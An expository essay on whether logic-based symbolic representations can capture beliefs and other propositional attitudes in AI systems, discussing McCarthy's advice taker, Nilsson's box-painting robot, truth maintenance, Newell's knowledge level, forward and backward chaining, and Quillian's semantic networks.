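# Can logic-based symbolic representations capture the content of beliefs and other propositional attitudes in AI systems?

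## What would it mean for logic to capture a belief?

Symbolic AI builds programs out of explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them. Logicism, one of its oldest programmes, is the view that a system's knowledge should consist mainly of logical sentences, and that the system should use this knowledge by drawing inferences from it. The designer writes down what the system is to take as true, such as that a certain door is open, as formulas in a notation that logicians devised for mathematics. These formulas, some of which may be false, make up the system's knowledge base. An inference engine, a program that derives new formulas from old ones, then works out what else the system should accept.

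John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed the "advice taker" at a conference in Teddington, England, in November 1958. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) describes it as a program that would reason with sentences in a formal language and that people could improve simply by telling it things. McCarthy (1990), in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, later described this as the first proposal to use logic to express what a program knows.

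We might naturally say that such a program believes the door is open. Whether that is literally true depends on what a belief is and what a formula must do to capture one.

### Believing, wanting and fearing the same thing

Suppose that, in one village, a farmer wants it to rain, a couple planning an outdoor wedding fear that it will rain, and a forecaster believes that it will. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes because each is directed at something that can be true or false. The villagers' states share the content that it will rain but differ in attitude. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) describes the contrast between knowing and fearing as "same content, different attitude".

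The attitude matters as much as the content. If the sky stays clear, the forecaster's belief is false and the forecaster ought to give it up, but the farmer's want is merely unsatisfied, not mistaken. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, meaning that a belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to come to fit a want.

Everyday explanations of behaviour rely on different attitudes sharing the same content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* repeats an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. John wants it to rain, believes that it will not rain unless he washes his car, and believes that he can wash it. Other things being equal, John will try to wash the car. The explanation works only because what John wants, that it rain, is also part of what he believes about washing the car. A notation for attitudes must therefore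 specify both the content and which attitude someone takes to it.

### What a proposition is

The content of the forecaster's belief is a proposition. An English speaker and a German speaker can believe the same proposition, although they would express it in different words. Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a proposition is.

On one account a proposition is a structured item, with parts arranged much like the words of a sentence; in the example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) uses, the proposition that Jason loves Patty has as its parts Jason, the relation of loving, and Patty. Propositions with different parts are different propositions, even if both are true in every possible circumstance. (The logician Gottlob Frege put ways of thinking about Jason and Patty in place of the people themselves.)

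Other philosophers identify a proposition with the set of possible situations in which it is true. The main problem is that all necessary truths are then the same proposition, so on this view anyone who believes that one and one make two also believes that there is no greatest number.

Fodor held that the object of a belief is a sentence in an inner "language of thought", physically present in the brain. On this view, a person believes that the earth moves when a sentence with that meaning is in their head and plays the role in their mental processes that is distinctive of belief.

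Storing formulas resembles Fodor's view, since a formula is a sentence of an artificial language, but the standard theory of what formulas mean is closer to the sets-of-situations view. "It is not the case that both doors are open" and "either the first door is not open or the second is not" are different sentences that are true in the same situations. A person might assent to one at once and hesitate over the other, so it matters whether the designer means to record the sentence or the set of situations.

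### How to read a formula

The notation is the predicate calculus, also called first-order logic, which describes the world in terms of objects, their properties and the relations between them. Names such as *john* or *door1* stand for objects, and predicates such as *Open* or *Blackmails* stand for properties and relations. A predicate followed by the right number of names makes a simple sentence. The connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if ... then") build larger sentences from smaller ones. The quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("for at least one") form general statements with variables such as *x*.

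| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| Open(door1) | Door 1 is open. |
| ¬Open(door1) | Door 1 is not open. |
| Open(door1) ∨ Open(door2) | Door 1 or door 2 is open, or both are. |
| Raining → Wet(garden) | If it is raining, the garden is wet. |
| ∀x (Dog(x) → Mammal(x)) | Every dog is a mammal. |
| ∃x (Adult(x) ∧ Blackmails(x, john)) | Some adult is blackmailing John. |

The order of quantifiers matters. ∀x ∃y Loves(x, y) means that everyone loves someone or other, while ∃y ∀x Loves(x, y) means that there is one person whom everyone loves. The arrow in P → Q is weaker than the English "if". The formula is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. Brachman and Levesque advise reading it as "not P, or Q".

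Unlike a plain list of facts, this apparatus can record partial knowledge. Robert Moore made this the centre of the case for logic in *The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning* (1982). He pointed out that ∃ lets one state that somebody is blackmailing John without knowing who, and ∨ lets one state that one of two things is true without knowing which. Negation separates knowing that the door is not open from not knowing that it is. Beliefs are often partial in this way. A detective who is sure that one of two suspects did it has a definite belief but no single name to enter in a table.

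### What follows, and what a program derives

The formula Dog(fido) does not by itself determine that *Dog* stands for dogs. Logicians therefore define truth relative to an interpretation, which picks out a collection of objects and assigns one of them to each name, a set of them to each one-place predicate, and a set of pairs of them to each two-place predicate. Dog(fido) is true on an interpretation if the object assigned to *fido* belongs to the set assigned to *Dog*. Every sentence of the language is either true or false on a given interpretation. Each formula a designer adds to a knowledge base rules out the interpretations on which it is false. This fits Moore's view that someone does not know anything if their "knowledge" excludes no way the world might be.

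A set of formulas entails another formula when every interpretation that makes the whole set true also makes that formula true. Dog(fido) does not entail Mammal(fido), since on some interpretations *Dog* stands for dogs and *Mammal* stands for planets. If the designer adds ∀x (Dog(x) → Mammal(x)), the two formulas together entail Mammal(fido). Designers have an intended interpretation in mind, the objects and relations they mean the symbols to stand for. The program has no access to this interpretation, but if the formulas in its knowledge base are true on it, every formula they entail is true on it too.

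Entailments can be far from obvious, as an example that both Moore and Brachman and Levesque use makes plain. Three blocks stand in a stack. The top one is green, the bottom one is not, and nobody has said what colour the middle one is. Is there a green block directly on top of one that is not green? There is. If the middle block is green, it sits on the bottom one, which is not; if the middle block is not green, the top one sits on it. Four formulas describe the stack:

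On(a, b), On(b, c), Green(a), ¬Green(c)

Together they entail ∃x ∃y (Green(x) ∧ ¬Green(y) ∧ On(x, y)), but they do not entail that any particular pair of blocks satisfies this formula.

Entailment is a relation that holds whether or not anyone has noticed it. Derivation is a process in which a person or a program writes down new formulas by applying rules that depend only on the shape of the old ones. The best-known rule, modus ponens, derives Q from P → Q and P. A program can apply it by matching patterns, without any information about what P and Q stand for. A set of rules is sound if it produces only entailed formulas, and complete if it can produce all of them.

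The stack of blocks shows how the two notions differ. A program that holds only those four formulas and has modus ponens as its only rule can derive nothing from them, because none contains a conditional. The answer follows from the stored formulas, but the program cannot derive it without a rule for reasoning by cases.

### Three claims in one word

The question of whether logic can capture a belief may mean any of three things, and answering yes to one does not settle the others.

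The content claim is that logic can state what someone believes. For the belief that the door is open, there is a formula that, on its intended interpretation, is true in exactly the circumstances in which the belief is true. A formula written on a card can meet this standard even though the card has no beliefs. The content claim is harder to defend for beliefs that are hard to express in logic, such as beliefs about other people's beliefs and everyday generalisations that people know have exceptions.

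According to the inference claim, logic can also model how beliefs give rise to further beliefs. Someone who believes that if it rains it will pour, and then comes to believe that it will rain, will typically conclude that it will pour. A program that holds P → Q and receives P will write down Q. Fodor, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, emphasized that one belief causes another in a pattern that mirrors the logical relation between their contents, and that a machine that responds only to the shapes of symbols can reproduce this pattern. The match between logic and human inference can fail, because people do not draw most of the conclusions that their beliefs entail, and they readily draw conclusions that their beliefs do not entail, such as that a bird they have just heard about can fly. Even a perfect match would leave open whether the program has the beliefs, since a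 program could trace a suspect's reasoning without sharing any of the suspect's beliefs.

The boldest claim is the possession claim, that a system that has such formulas and uses them in the right way thereby has beliefs. Fodor's theory of the human mind has this form. On his theory, someone believes that it will rain when they have an inner sentence that means that it will rain and plays the role of a belief. An inference engine can plausibly give a stored formula a role, but it is a separate question whether the formula means anything apart from the designer's reading of it. The philosopher John Searle argued that running such a program never amounts to understanding.

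Brachman and Levesque compare two tiny programs that print the colour of whatever the user names. Both print "It's yellow" for the sky. The first consists of separate printing instructions for snow, grass and sky. The second stores the colours of snow and sky as facts, and infers the colour of grass from the facts that grass is made of vegetation and that vegetation is green. An observer could say of either program that it believes the sky is yellow, but only the second has a knowledge base. A designer can correct the second program's mistake about the sky by changing one fact, and can reuse its facts in a program that lists all the white things.

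Does the stored fact make the second program a believer and the first one not? In 1990, McCarthy defended ascribing beliefs to machines that store no sentences, even a thermostat. Brachman and Levesque think it is out of place to talk of thermostats having beliefs, and warn that such talk can fool users into thinking a system knows more than it does. Dispositionalists hold that believing something is just being disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways, and neither program seems to do enough to count as a believer by that standard. So the possession claim can be challenged both by those who think formulas are not enough for belief and by those who think belief does not need them. The questions that follow take up the claims one by one.

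### A system's own beliefs and other people's

Each of the three claims can be about the system's own beliefs or about beliefs it attributes to others. If Open(door1) is in the knowledge base, the system takes the door to be open, and no formula has to mention belief. To record that Mary believes the door is open, the system needs a formula about Mary that doesn't settle whether the door is open, so that the knowledge base can also contain ¬Open(door1) if Mary is wrong.

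The obvious way to write that Mary believes the door is open, Believes(mary, Open(door1)), is ungrammatical in the predicate calculus, because a predicate's arguments must be expressions for objects and Open(door1) is a sentence. McCarthy's advice taker already had a premise of this kind, want(at(I, airport)), which puts at(I, airport), elsewhere used as a sentence, in the position of a name.

Reasoning about one's own beliefs differs from reasoning about someone else's. Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, starts from the old puzzle of why "P is true, but I don't believe P" is a very odd thing to say when "P is true, but he doesn't believe P" is ordinary. Moore's logic for a system that reflects on its own beliefs adds a symbol L, where LP means "I believe P". LP is true of a system exactly when P is among its beliefs. This definition would not work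 for another person, such as Mary, because the system has to find out or guess what she believes.

### Three uses of logic

Not all researchers who use logic in AI are trying to give machines beliefs. Moore's *The Role of Logic in Artificial Intelligence* lists three applications of logic: as an analytical tool, as a formalism for representing knowledge together with a method of reasoning, and as a programming language.

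Analysis requires the fewest assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, logical theories in AI are independent of implementations, so a researcher can use formulas to work out what a system ought to conclude even if the system contains no formulas. This requires the content claim and some standard of good inference, but no claim about what goes on inside the machine. Allen Newell, another founder of the field, thought in 1980 that logic should be used only for analysis. Moore agreed with him about analysis. He argued that if a piece of data, in any notation, represents the assertion that John hit Mary, then it is true if John did and false if he did not, and that the study of this relation is logic. But he disagreed with Newell about reasoning, because he thought only something like logic could handle cases such as the unseen colour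 of the middle block.

McCarthy's stronger view, that nobody can build a reasoning system without first having a logical account of the reasoning, remains controversial. Many AI researchers see no need for such an account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) notes that what machine learning produces typically has no discernible relation to logic.

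The question of whether logic can capture beliefs arises most directly when machines use logic for representation, as in the machine that the computer scientist Nils Nilsson described, because their stored formulas help to determine what they do. Using logic as a programming language does not settle anything about belief, since a programmer might choose the logic-based language Prolog to sort invoices.

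## How can a database of formulas serve as a system's beliefs?

McCarthy wanted stored sentences to determine what a machine does next, as instructions do in an ordinary program. Earlier programs had handled logical formulas only as their subject matter. The Logic Theory Machine of Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw searched for proofs in logic, but its search methods were written in its code, so improving them required reprogramming it. McCarthy planned to put as many of the advice taker's methods as possible into sentences too, because he thought a program could learn only what people could have told it.

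### A trip to the airport

In McCarthy's example, a traveller sitting at a desk at home has a car there and wants to get to the airport. Some of the program's formulas state particular facts: at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), at(home, county) and at(airport, county). Others state general rules. If one thing is at a second and the second is at a third, the first is at the third. The traveller can walk from one spot to another within a walkable place, such as the home. Once at the car, the traveller can drive it from one spot to another within a drivable place, such as the county. Going somewhere results in being there. The formula want(at(I, airport)) states the goal.

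From these premises the program derives that the traveller can walk to the car and would then be there, that the traveller could then drive to the airport, and that the two steps together end at the airport. By another premise, if a series of actions leads from the present situation to something wanted, the program should do the first action. It therefore derives do(go(desk, car, walking)). The program treats any formula of this form as a command and carries it out.

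Only the goal and the traveller's present position are specific to the problem. McCarthy expected a competent machine to have everything else in memory already. He deliberately left out any formula for the fact that one can drive from home to the airport. A county with 100 known places would need 4,950 such formulas, one for each pair, and nobody remembers them all.

In the discussion after the talk, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called McCarthy's proposal half-baked. He doubted that "walk to the car" followed from the premises in any serious sense, since a taxi might be cheaper or the traveller might cancel the flight. McCarthy replied that the logic should be faultless, though nobody could guarantee the premises. He seems right about the logic, because the conclusion does follow from the premise about doing the first step of any plan that leads to something wanted. But the taxi example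 shows that this premise is a bad one, because sensible people do not start every plan that would work. A formula can be mistaken just as a belief can, and a system that reasons correctly from a mistaken formula can then act on the mistake.

Bar-Hillel's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that a machine with millions of stored facts has to find the few relevant to getting to the airport before it can deduce anything from them. McCarthy only sketched a solution, which was to file the facts about travel under the formula want(at(I, x)) so that any goal of that form would retrieve them.

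### What a designer must be able to leave open

Nils Nilsson defended McCarthy's programme in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, which circulated as a draft in 1987 and appeared in 1991. He starts from three theses. The first is that intelligent machines will have knowledge of their environments, which is probably true by definition. The second is that the most versatile machines will have declarative knowledge. This consists of sentences that a reasoning process uses, whereas procedural knowledge shows only in how a program runs. The third is that the language of those sentences must be at least as expressive as the predicate calculus.

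Nilsson limits his claim about declarative knowledge to "versatile" machines. He grants that some successful AI systems store no sentences about the world. The advantage of sentences is that a machine can use them in ways its designer never thought of.

The argument for the predicate calculus is largely Moore's point about partial knowledge. In a language without "or", "not" and "some", a designer who knows only that a box is either blue or green has to pick a colour or leave the colour out. The language also needs "all", because otherwise the designer would have to list every box to state that they are all green. English has all four words, but Nilsson thinks it is too ambiguous for storing a machine's knowledge, because the meaning of an English sentence depends so much on where and when someone says it.

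McCarthy illustrated "all" in 1990 with the facts that a container is sterile if every bacterium in it is dead and that heating a container kills any bacterium inside. A Prolog program he wrote to apply these facts has to go through a list of named bacteria and check each one. With the same facts in the full predicate calculus, a system can prove that a heated container is sterile without any list. The predicate calculus version is much closer to what a person believes when they boil a jar before making jam.

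### Nilsson's machine

Nilsson describes a machine and its world as two systems, each with its own states, that keep changing one another. Four functions connect them.

| Function | What it takes | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| see | the state of the world | an input to the machine |
| mem | that input and the machine's present state | the machine's next state |
| act | the same input and machine state | an action |
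| effect | the action and the state of the world | the next state of the world |

The function *see* gives the same input for many different states of the world. A camera facing the front of a box, for example, produces the same picture whatever colour the back is. Each state of the machine includes a store of formulas. When an input arrives, *mem* may add, change or delete formulas, and the designer hopes that these changes track the changes that *effect* makes in the world. Without new input, *mem* may still change the store by inference. Because the store may misdescribe the world, Nilsson concedes that "beliefs" would be a better word than "knowledge" for its contents.

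Now suppose that the machine is a robot for painting boxes green. Its *act* function contains a rule: if the store includes a formula Box(n), for some name n, paint the object that n names. The store holds two formulas:

∀x (Blue(x) → Box(x))

Blue(G17)

Together they entail that G17 is a box, but the robot does nothing, because the rule in *act* responds to formulas purely as strings of symbols and the store contains no string of the form Box(n). First *mem* has to substitute G17 for x in the general formula, which gives Blue(G17) → Box(G17), and then apply modus ponens to get Box(G17). Once that formula is in the store, the rule applies and the robot paints G17.

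Box(G17) ruled out no states of the world beyond those the other two formulas already ruled out together. Yet the robot painted the box only after deriving the formula. Nilsson calls this part of *mem*'s work "reasoning", by which he means rewriting what is in the store into a form that *act* can use.

A designer could get the same behaviour more simply by wiring a camera to a paint sprayer so that anything blue sets it off, and this hard-wired robot would be faster. But if yellow things turn out to be boxes too, someone has to rewire it, whereas Nilsson's robot needs one more formula, ∀x (Yellow(x) → Box(x)). Nilsson admits that a machine that can use its knowledge in many ways has to spend time searching for the right one.

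Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, a reply to Nilsson, credits logicists with putting the content of what a system represents at the centre of AI, but criticises them for seeking a description of knowledge that is completely independent of its use. McCarthy's filing scheme for the airport problem gives some support to this criticism. Whether the car is at home does not depend on why anyone wants to know, but McCarthy had to file the program's general facts about travel by the goals they served so that the program could find them quickly enough.

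### Why a stored formula is like a belief

*A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Levesque and Brachman, 1985) contrasts a knowledge base with the comments in a program. A comment that reads "the door is open" may be true or false, but the computer ignores it, so deleting it doesn't change what the program does. For any item in a knowledge base, we should be able to say what the world would have to be like for that item to be true. The item must also influence the system's behaviour in a way that agrees with our reading of it. Box(G17) meets both conditions, since it is true if G17 is a box and it leads a box-painting robot to paint G17.

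Beliefs affect action in combination, and people can acquire the same belief in different ways. Brachman and Levesque borrow an example from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. We normally leave a room when we hear a fire alarm, but we stay if we believe that somebody is testing it, and a memo, a colleague or a sign on the door could each give us that belief. Pylyshyn calls such behaviour cognitively penetrable. The blink reflex is not, because no belief about a puff of air stops the blink. Nilsson's robot is penetrable in a small way, since it will paint G17 whether someone enters Box(G17) or other formulas from which *mem* can derive it.

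A program can store sentences without those sentences serving as its beliefs. McCarthy described a common sort of program that keeps sentences in memory but draws conclusions by special-purpose rules, and noted that adding a true sentence may spoil the program. The sentences in such a program are poor candidates for beliefs because their effect depends so heavily on whether they have the form the rules require.

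### Telling and asking

*Foundations of a functional approach to knowledge representation* (1984) proposes to characterise a knowledge base by what one can ask it and tell it about some subject, without mentioning the data structures inside. This is similar to how we deal with people's beliefs, which we learn mainly by asking and change mainly by telling people things. Researchers call the two operations TELL, which adds a formula to what the system takes to be true, and ASK, which takes a formula and returns "yes", "no" or "unknown".

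According to Levesque and Brachman, ASK should determine whether a formula is true, assuming that everything the system believes is true. The answer should be "yes" if the knowledge base entails the formula, "no" if it entails the formula's negation, and "unknown" otherwise. Suppose a user tells the system Blue(G17) and ∀x (Blue(x) → Box(x)). If the user then asks about Box(G17), the answer is "yes", although nobody told the system that G17 is a box. If the user asks about Box(G18), the answer is "unknown". A plain table of boxes would have no entry for either object, so it could not treat them differently.

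No program can carry out ASK perfectly for the whole predicate calculus, because no algorithm can decide, for every formula, whether it follows from a given set. Levesque and Brachman imagine a robot that needs to know where its umbrella is before it can act and gets stuck on a hard logical problem. Designers therefore have to restrict the language or let ASK sometimes fail to find an answer. Keeping the expressive power that Nilsson's third thesis requires makes ASK somewhat less reliable.

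TELL also has a problem, because it can add contradictory formulas to the database. Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, notes that every formula follows from a contradiction. If one user tells the system Blue(G17) and another tells it ¬Blue(G17), a perfect ASK will answer "yes" to everything, including whether the moon is a box, but people who contradict themselves do not believe everything. A system that keeps receiving new formulas therefore needs a way to retract old ones.

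### Taking a belief back

Deleting the mistaken formula is not enough, because its consequences may already be in the store. Suppose a system detects the alarm and concludes that there is a fire and that it should therefore leave the building. Then someone tells it that the alarm was a test. The formula about the fire is now a separate entry, with no record of where it came from. A system that derived each answer afresh from what people had told it would avoid this problem. But Sandewall (2008) explains in *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning* that the advice taker was meant to draw conclusions continuously as information arrived, without waiting for a question.

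The remedy is to store reasons along with conclusions. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a truth maintenance system, which records the justifications for a program's beliefs and updates the beliefs when new information comes in. A justification can cite other beliefs or the absence of a belief. For example, the belief that there is a fire might rest on the belief that the alarm is ringing and on the lack of any belief that someone is testing it. When the system learns of a test, this justification fails. If the system has also detected smoke, the belief in a fire has a second justification and survives. Otherwise the system drops it, along with any conclusion that depended only on it, such as that people should leave the building.

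The records also help resolve contradictions. Doyle's method follows the recorded reasons back to the assumptions that produced a contradiction and revises one of them. A simple problem-solving program instead undoes its choices one at a time, starting with the latest, whether or not they contributed to the contradiction.

Sandewall had built a similar program in Sweden in 1967, ten years before Doyle's paper. The program, Lisp A, listed the propositions supporting a conclusion under the heading BECAUSE, and withdrew the conclusion once it had no justifications left. Doyle later called the method "reason maintenance" and pointed out that it applies to all sorts of mental structures besides beliefs.

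Tracking reasons does not always lead a system to revise its formulas correctly, as Nilsson's robot shows. The robot's only reason for Box(G17) was Blue(G17), which was true until the robot painted G17 green. Blue(G17) must then be removed, and a system that merely follows its records will also withdraw Box(G17), although painting a box does not stop it from being a box. The designer can avoid this by writing that G17 was blue at a certain time, which remains true after any repainting, but then every formula about a changeable fact needs a time.

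### Must the sentences be inside?

In an MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I*, Smith (1982) named the assumption behind this approach the knowledge representation hypothesis. Rapaport (2004), in *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis*, reproduces Smith's two formulations of it. According to one, any process that can reason intelligently about the world must consist in part of structures "of a roughly linguistic sort" that represent its knowledge and beliefs, and an inner process manipulates these structures according to their shape alone. The other requires structures that outside observers naturally read as propositions and that, independently of any such reading, play an essential causal role in producing the process's behaviour.

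Nilsson's robot fits this description closely, as does any knowledge base that passes the two tests Levesque and Brachman drew from the hypothesis. But the hypothesis is about all intelligent processes, including people's, and building systems that satisfy it shows only that beliefs could work this way.

Newell started instead from what we do when we credit someone with knowledge. Engineers can describe the same computer as electrical circuits or, at a higher level, as a program that manipulates symbols. Newell proposed a further level above the program, the knowledge level, where an observer describes an agent only by its goals, its knowledge and the actions open to it. The observer predicts the agent's behaviour by assuming that if it knows of something it can do to achieve a goal, it will do it. Newell calls this the principle of rationality, and he defines knowledge as whatever an observer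 can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour can be predicted from this principle. A woman who expects her brother to mend the car because he knows about cars is describing him at the knowledge level, and she needs no opinion about how his brain stores that knowledge.

What a system knows and wants is often not enough to predict what it will do. Newell's example is Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a rival of hers whom he would have to marry. We could not predict which door she chooses even from a complete account of what she knows and wants.

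Newell also denies that any physical structure in the agent is its knowledge. A chess player looking at the board can tell whether the queen can take the pawn, whether it could if the bishop moved or the rook were gone, and so on without end. No finite list of sentences could hold all these answers, and a good player works them out as needed. This shows that an agent knows more than any list could contain, but a logicist can accept that, since Box(G17) followed from what Nilsson's robot had stored even before the robot derived it. Newell adds that the symbols from which an agent works things out need not be sentences. They could be logical formulas, but they could also be models, pictures or remembered scenes.

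Levesque and Brachman accept both ideas. They assume Smith's hypothesis about what is inside a knowledge-based system, and then study such systems at Newell's level, by what the world would be like if the stored sentences were true. The two ideas can give different results for a system with no sentences inside. As long as people show Nilsson's robot and the hard-wired one only blue things, an observer could ascribe to both the knowledge that blue things are boxes. By Newell's definition both would have it, but only Nilsson's robot contains anything that Smith would count as representing it. If people then tell both robots that yellow things are boxes too, only Nilsson's starts painting yellow things, so an observer at Newell's level can also tell the robots apart.

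The disagreement is therefore about a different kind of system, one that adjusts to what people tell it as flexibly as a person does, but in which nobody can find anything that reads as a sentence. Newell thought that such a system would need symbols of some sort, but under his definition we could ascribe knowledge to it from its behaviour alone. If Smith's hypothesis is true, no such system can exist.

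## How do beliefs relate by content, and how does chaining link them into a network?

Nilsson's robot had only two formulas to combine, but a useful knowledge base may hold thousands. What a program can do with each formula depends on how it relates to the others. Six formulas about a canary called Tweety show the main relations.

| No. | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canary(tweety) | Tweety is a canary. |
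| 2 | ∀x (Canary(x) → Bird(x)) | Every canary is a bird. |
| 3 | ∀x (Canary(x) → Yellow(x)) | Every canary is yellow. |
| 4 | ∀x (Bird(x) → Animal(x)) | Every bird is an animal. |
| 5 | ∀x (Bird(x) → Winged(x)) | Every bird has wings. |
| 6 | ∀x (Animal(x) → Breathes(x)) | Every animal breathes. |

### How one formula bears on another

Formulas 1, 2 and 3 all contain the predicate *Canary*. Modus ponens can combine two formulas only if they have a predicate in common, so a program can use shared symbols to find formulas worth trying together. Sharing a symbol does not make one formula support another, though. For example, Canary(tweety) and ¬Canary(polly) share a predicate, but neither supports the other.

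Entailment often takes several formulas at once. Formulas 2 and 4 together entail that every canary is an animal, but neither does alone. The same is true of contradiction. Suppose somebody tells the system ¬Breathes(tweety). This is consistent with each of the six formulas individually, but it contradicts formulas 1, 2, 4 and 6 taken together. Any three of those four are consistent with it. If the new formula is true, at least one of the four must be false, but logic alone doesn't determine which. If Tweety has died, formula 6 is false, and if Tweety is a china ornament, formula 1 is false.

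A belief can also be someone's reason for another belief, which is a different relation from entailment. Every formula entails itself, but nobody's reason for thinking that Tweety is a canary is that Tweety is a canary. Hearing a song from a covered cage is a good reason to believe that there is a bird inside, but it doesn't entail that there is one. Reasons also depend on history. If a visitor concludes that Tweety is a bird from seeing its beak and wings, that remains their reason even if they later learn formulas 1 and 2, which entail that Tweety is a bird. The justifications in Doyle's truth maintenance system recorded this history, which no one could reconstruct from the formulas alone.

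### Matching by unification

Formula 1 is about Tweety and the condition of formula 2 is about x, so modus ponens does not apply until the program replaces x with *tweety*. Unification finds such substitutions by comparing two expressions part by part. Where a variable in one expression lines up with a name in the other, it replaces that variable with the name everywhere. It fails if the predicates differ or if two different names line up.

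Unification matches In(x, cage7), "x is in cage 7", with In(tweety, y), "Tweety is in y", by substituting *tweety* for x and *cage7* for y, so that both expressions become In(tweety, cage7). But In(x, x) does not unify with In(tweety, cage7), because x would have to be both the bird and the cage. Unification also keeps the result as general as possible. To match In(x, cage7) with In(z, cage7), it makes x and z the same variable. Substituting *tweety* for both would also work, but it would restrict the result to Tweety.

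Unification depends only on the shapes of the symbols. If one designer writes *Canary* and another writes *Canaries*, the program will not connect their formulas unless somebody adds a rule linking the two predicates.

### Forward and backward chaining

In forward chaining, a program applies every rule whose condition matches the facts it has, then does the same with the results.

| No. | Derived formula | From |
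|---|---|---|
| 7 | Bird(tweety) | 1 and 2 |
| 8 | Yellow(tweety) | 1 and 3 |
| 9 | Animal(tweety) | 7 and 4 |
| 10 | Winged(tweety) | 7 and 5 |
| 11 | Breathes(tweety) | 9 and 6 |

In each step unification puts *tweety* for x. After formula 11 no rule produces anything new, and the program stops.

In backward chaining, the program starts from a question and looks for rules whose conclusions would answer it. Suppose a user asks whether Tweety breathes, and the store holds only the original six formulas.

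| Goal | What matches it | What the program needs next |
|---|---|---|
| Breathes(tweety) | the conclusion of 6 | Animal(tweety) |
| Animal(tweety) | the conclusion of 4 | Bird(tweety) |
| Bird(tweety) | the conclusion of 2 | Canary(tweety) |
| Canary(tweety) | formula 1 itself | nothing; the answer is yes |

The program used three rules and never checked Tweety's colour or wings. If the user instead enters the query Breathes(z), meaning "what breathes?", the same steps end with *tweety* in place of z, so unification provides the answer as well as the match.

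Which direction is better depends on the case. Given ten thousand canaries, forward chaining would write fifty thousand new formulas whether or not anyone asked about them. Backward chaining does only the work needed to answer a question, but it repeats that work every time and can get stuck in a loop. Brachman and Levesque's facts about family life include the rule that if x is married to y, then y is married to x. A simple backward chainer given the goal of showing that John is married to Jane will turn it into the goal of showing that Jane is married to John, then back into the first goal, and so on for ever. To prevent this, programmers have to add a check for repeated goals.

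Both methods also miss some entailments. If the system learns that Polly does not breathe, its beliefs entail that Polly is not a canary, but a program that uses rules only from left to right will not derive this. The steps above also do not produce the general formula that every canary is an animal, because they derive only formulas about Tweety.

### The same formulas as a graph

A semantic network shows that general conclusion at a glance. Each of the six formulas becomes one labelled arrow:

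```
tweety --instance--> canary --subset--> bird --subset--> animal
                       |                 |                 |
                       | property        | property        | property
                       v                 v                 v
                     yellow            winged           breathes
```

The arrows in the diagram are the stored links. A program can follow them to add the links below, which correspond to formulas 7 to 11.

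| Derived link | Nodes on the path |
|---|---|
| tweety, instance, bird | canary |
| tweety, property, yellow | canary |
| tweety, instance, animal | canary, bird |
| tweety, property, winged | canary, bird |
| tweety, property, breathes | canary, bird, animal |

Following two subset arrows also leads from *canary* to *animal*, which gives the general formula that chaining from facts about Tweety did not produce.

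The labels *instance* and *subset* must stay distinct. English uses "is a" for both, as in "Tweety is a canary" and "a canary is a bird", but formulas 1 and 2 have different forms. Chaining subset links always yields another subset link, whereas chaining instance links may yield a false conclusion. For example, Tweety is a canary and the canary is a species, but Tweety is not a species.

### Quillian's memory

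M. Ross Quillian developed networks of this kind as a theory of human memory. In his dissertation, *Semantic Memory*, Quillian (1966) asked how memory might store the meanings of words so that people can use them as they do. A trained adult built the network largely by hand, from dictionary definitions and their own common knowledge. Given two words, Quillian's program looked for paths connecting them in the network, then composed English sentences about what it found. In one example, paths from "cry" and "comfort" meet at a shared node. That node could represent sadness, since crying expresses sadness and comforting relieves it.

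Quillian wanted a memory that could answer questions nobody had anticipated when storing the information. A program that stored text word for word could find statements that might be relevant but could not in general infer answers from them. Other programs had arranged everything in one fixed hierarchy, which Quillian thought too rigid for the variety of things people know.

Quillian (1969), in *The Teachable Language Comprehender*, simplified the format. Each concept's node begins with a pointer to a more general concept, its superset, followed by pointers to properties. Joe Smith's superset might be *man*, whose superset might be *person*, and so on to *animal*, so one kind of pointer covers both instance and subset. Given the phrase "lawyer's client", the program reported that it was about a client who employs a lawyer. The phrase does not mention employment, which the program got from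 its stored information about clients.

### Do people follow the links?

In 1969 Quillian and the psychologist Allan Collins tested whether human memory works like this. According to the university laboratory text *Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*, people read sentences such as "a robin is a bird" and pressed one button for true and another for false. Collins and Quillian assumed that memory stores each property only once, with the most general concept it applies to, and stores exceptions, such as the ostrich's inability to fly, with the specific concept. The Tweety graph follows the same principle, attaching breathing to *animal* without repeating it for birds or canaries.

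On this theory, someone can confirm that a canary is yellow without leaving the canary node, but they have to climb one level to confirm that it has wings and two to confirm that it breathes. Response times fitted this prediction, with each extra level adding about 75 milliseconds, both for properties and for category statements such as "a shark is an animal". Collins and Quillian made no such prediction for false sentences such as "a shark plays basketball", because people can reject them in too many ways.

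If the theory were right, people would do something like backward chaining. Someone who chained forward and stored every consequence when they first learned about canaries would not need to climb the hierarchy.

But the delays have other possible explanations. Loftus, Freedman and Loftus, in *Retrieval of words from subordinate and superordinate categories in semantic hierarchies*, gave people the name of a category and timed them as they named a member. People named a bird as quickly as an animal. Their speed depended on how common the word for the category's most frequent member was, which suggested that people go straight to a category without moving through the hierarchy to reach it.

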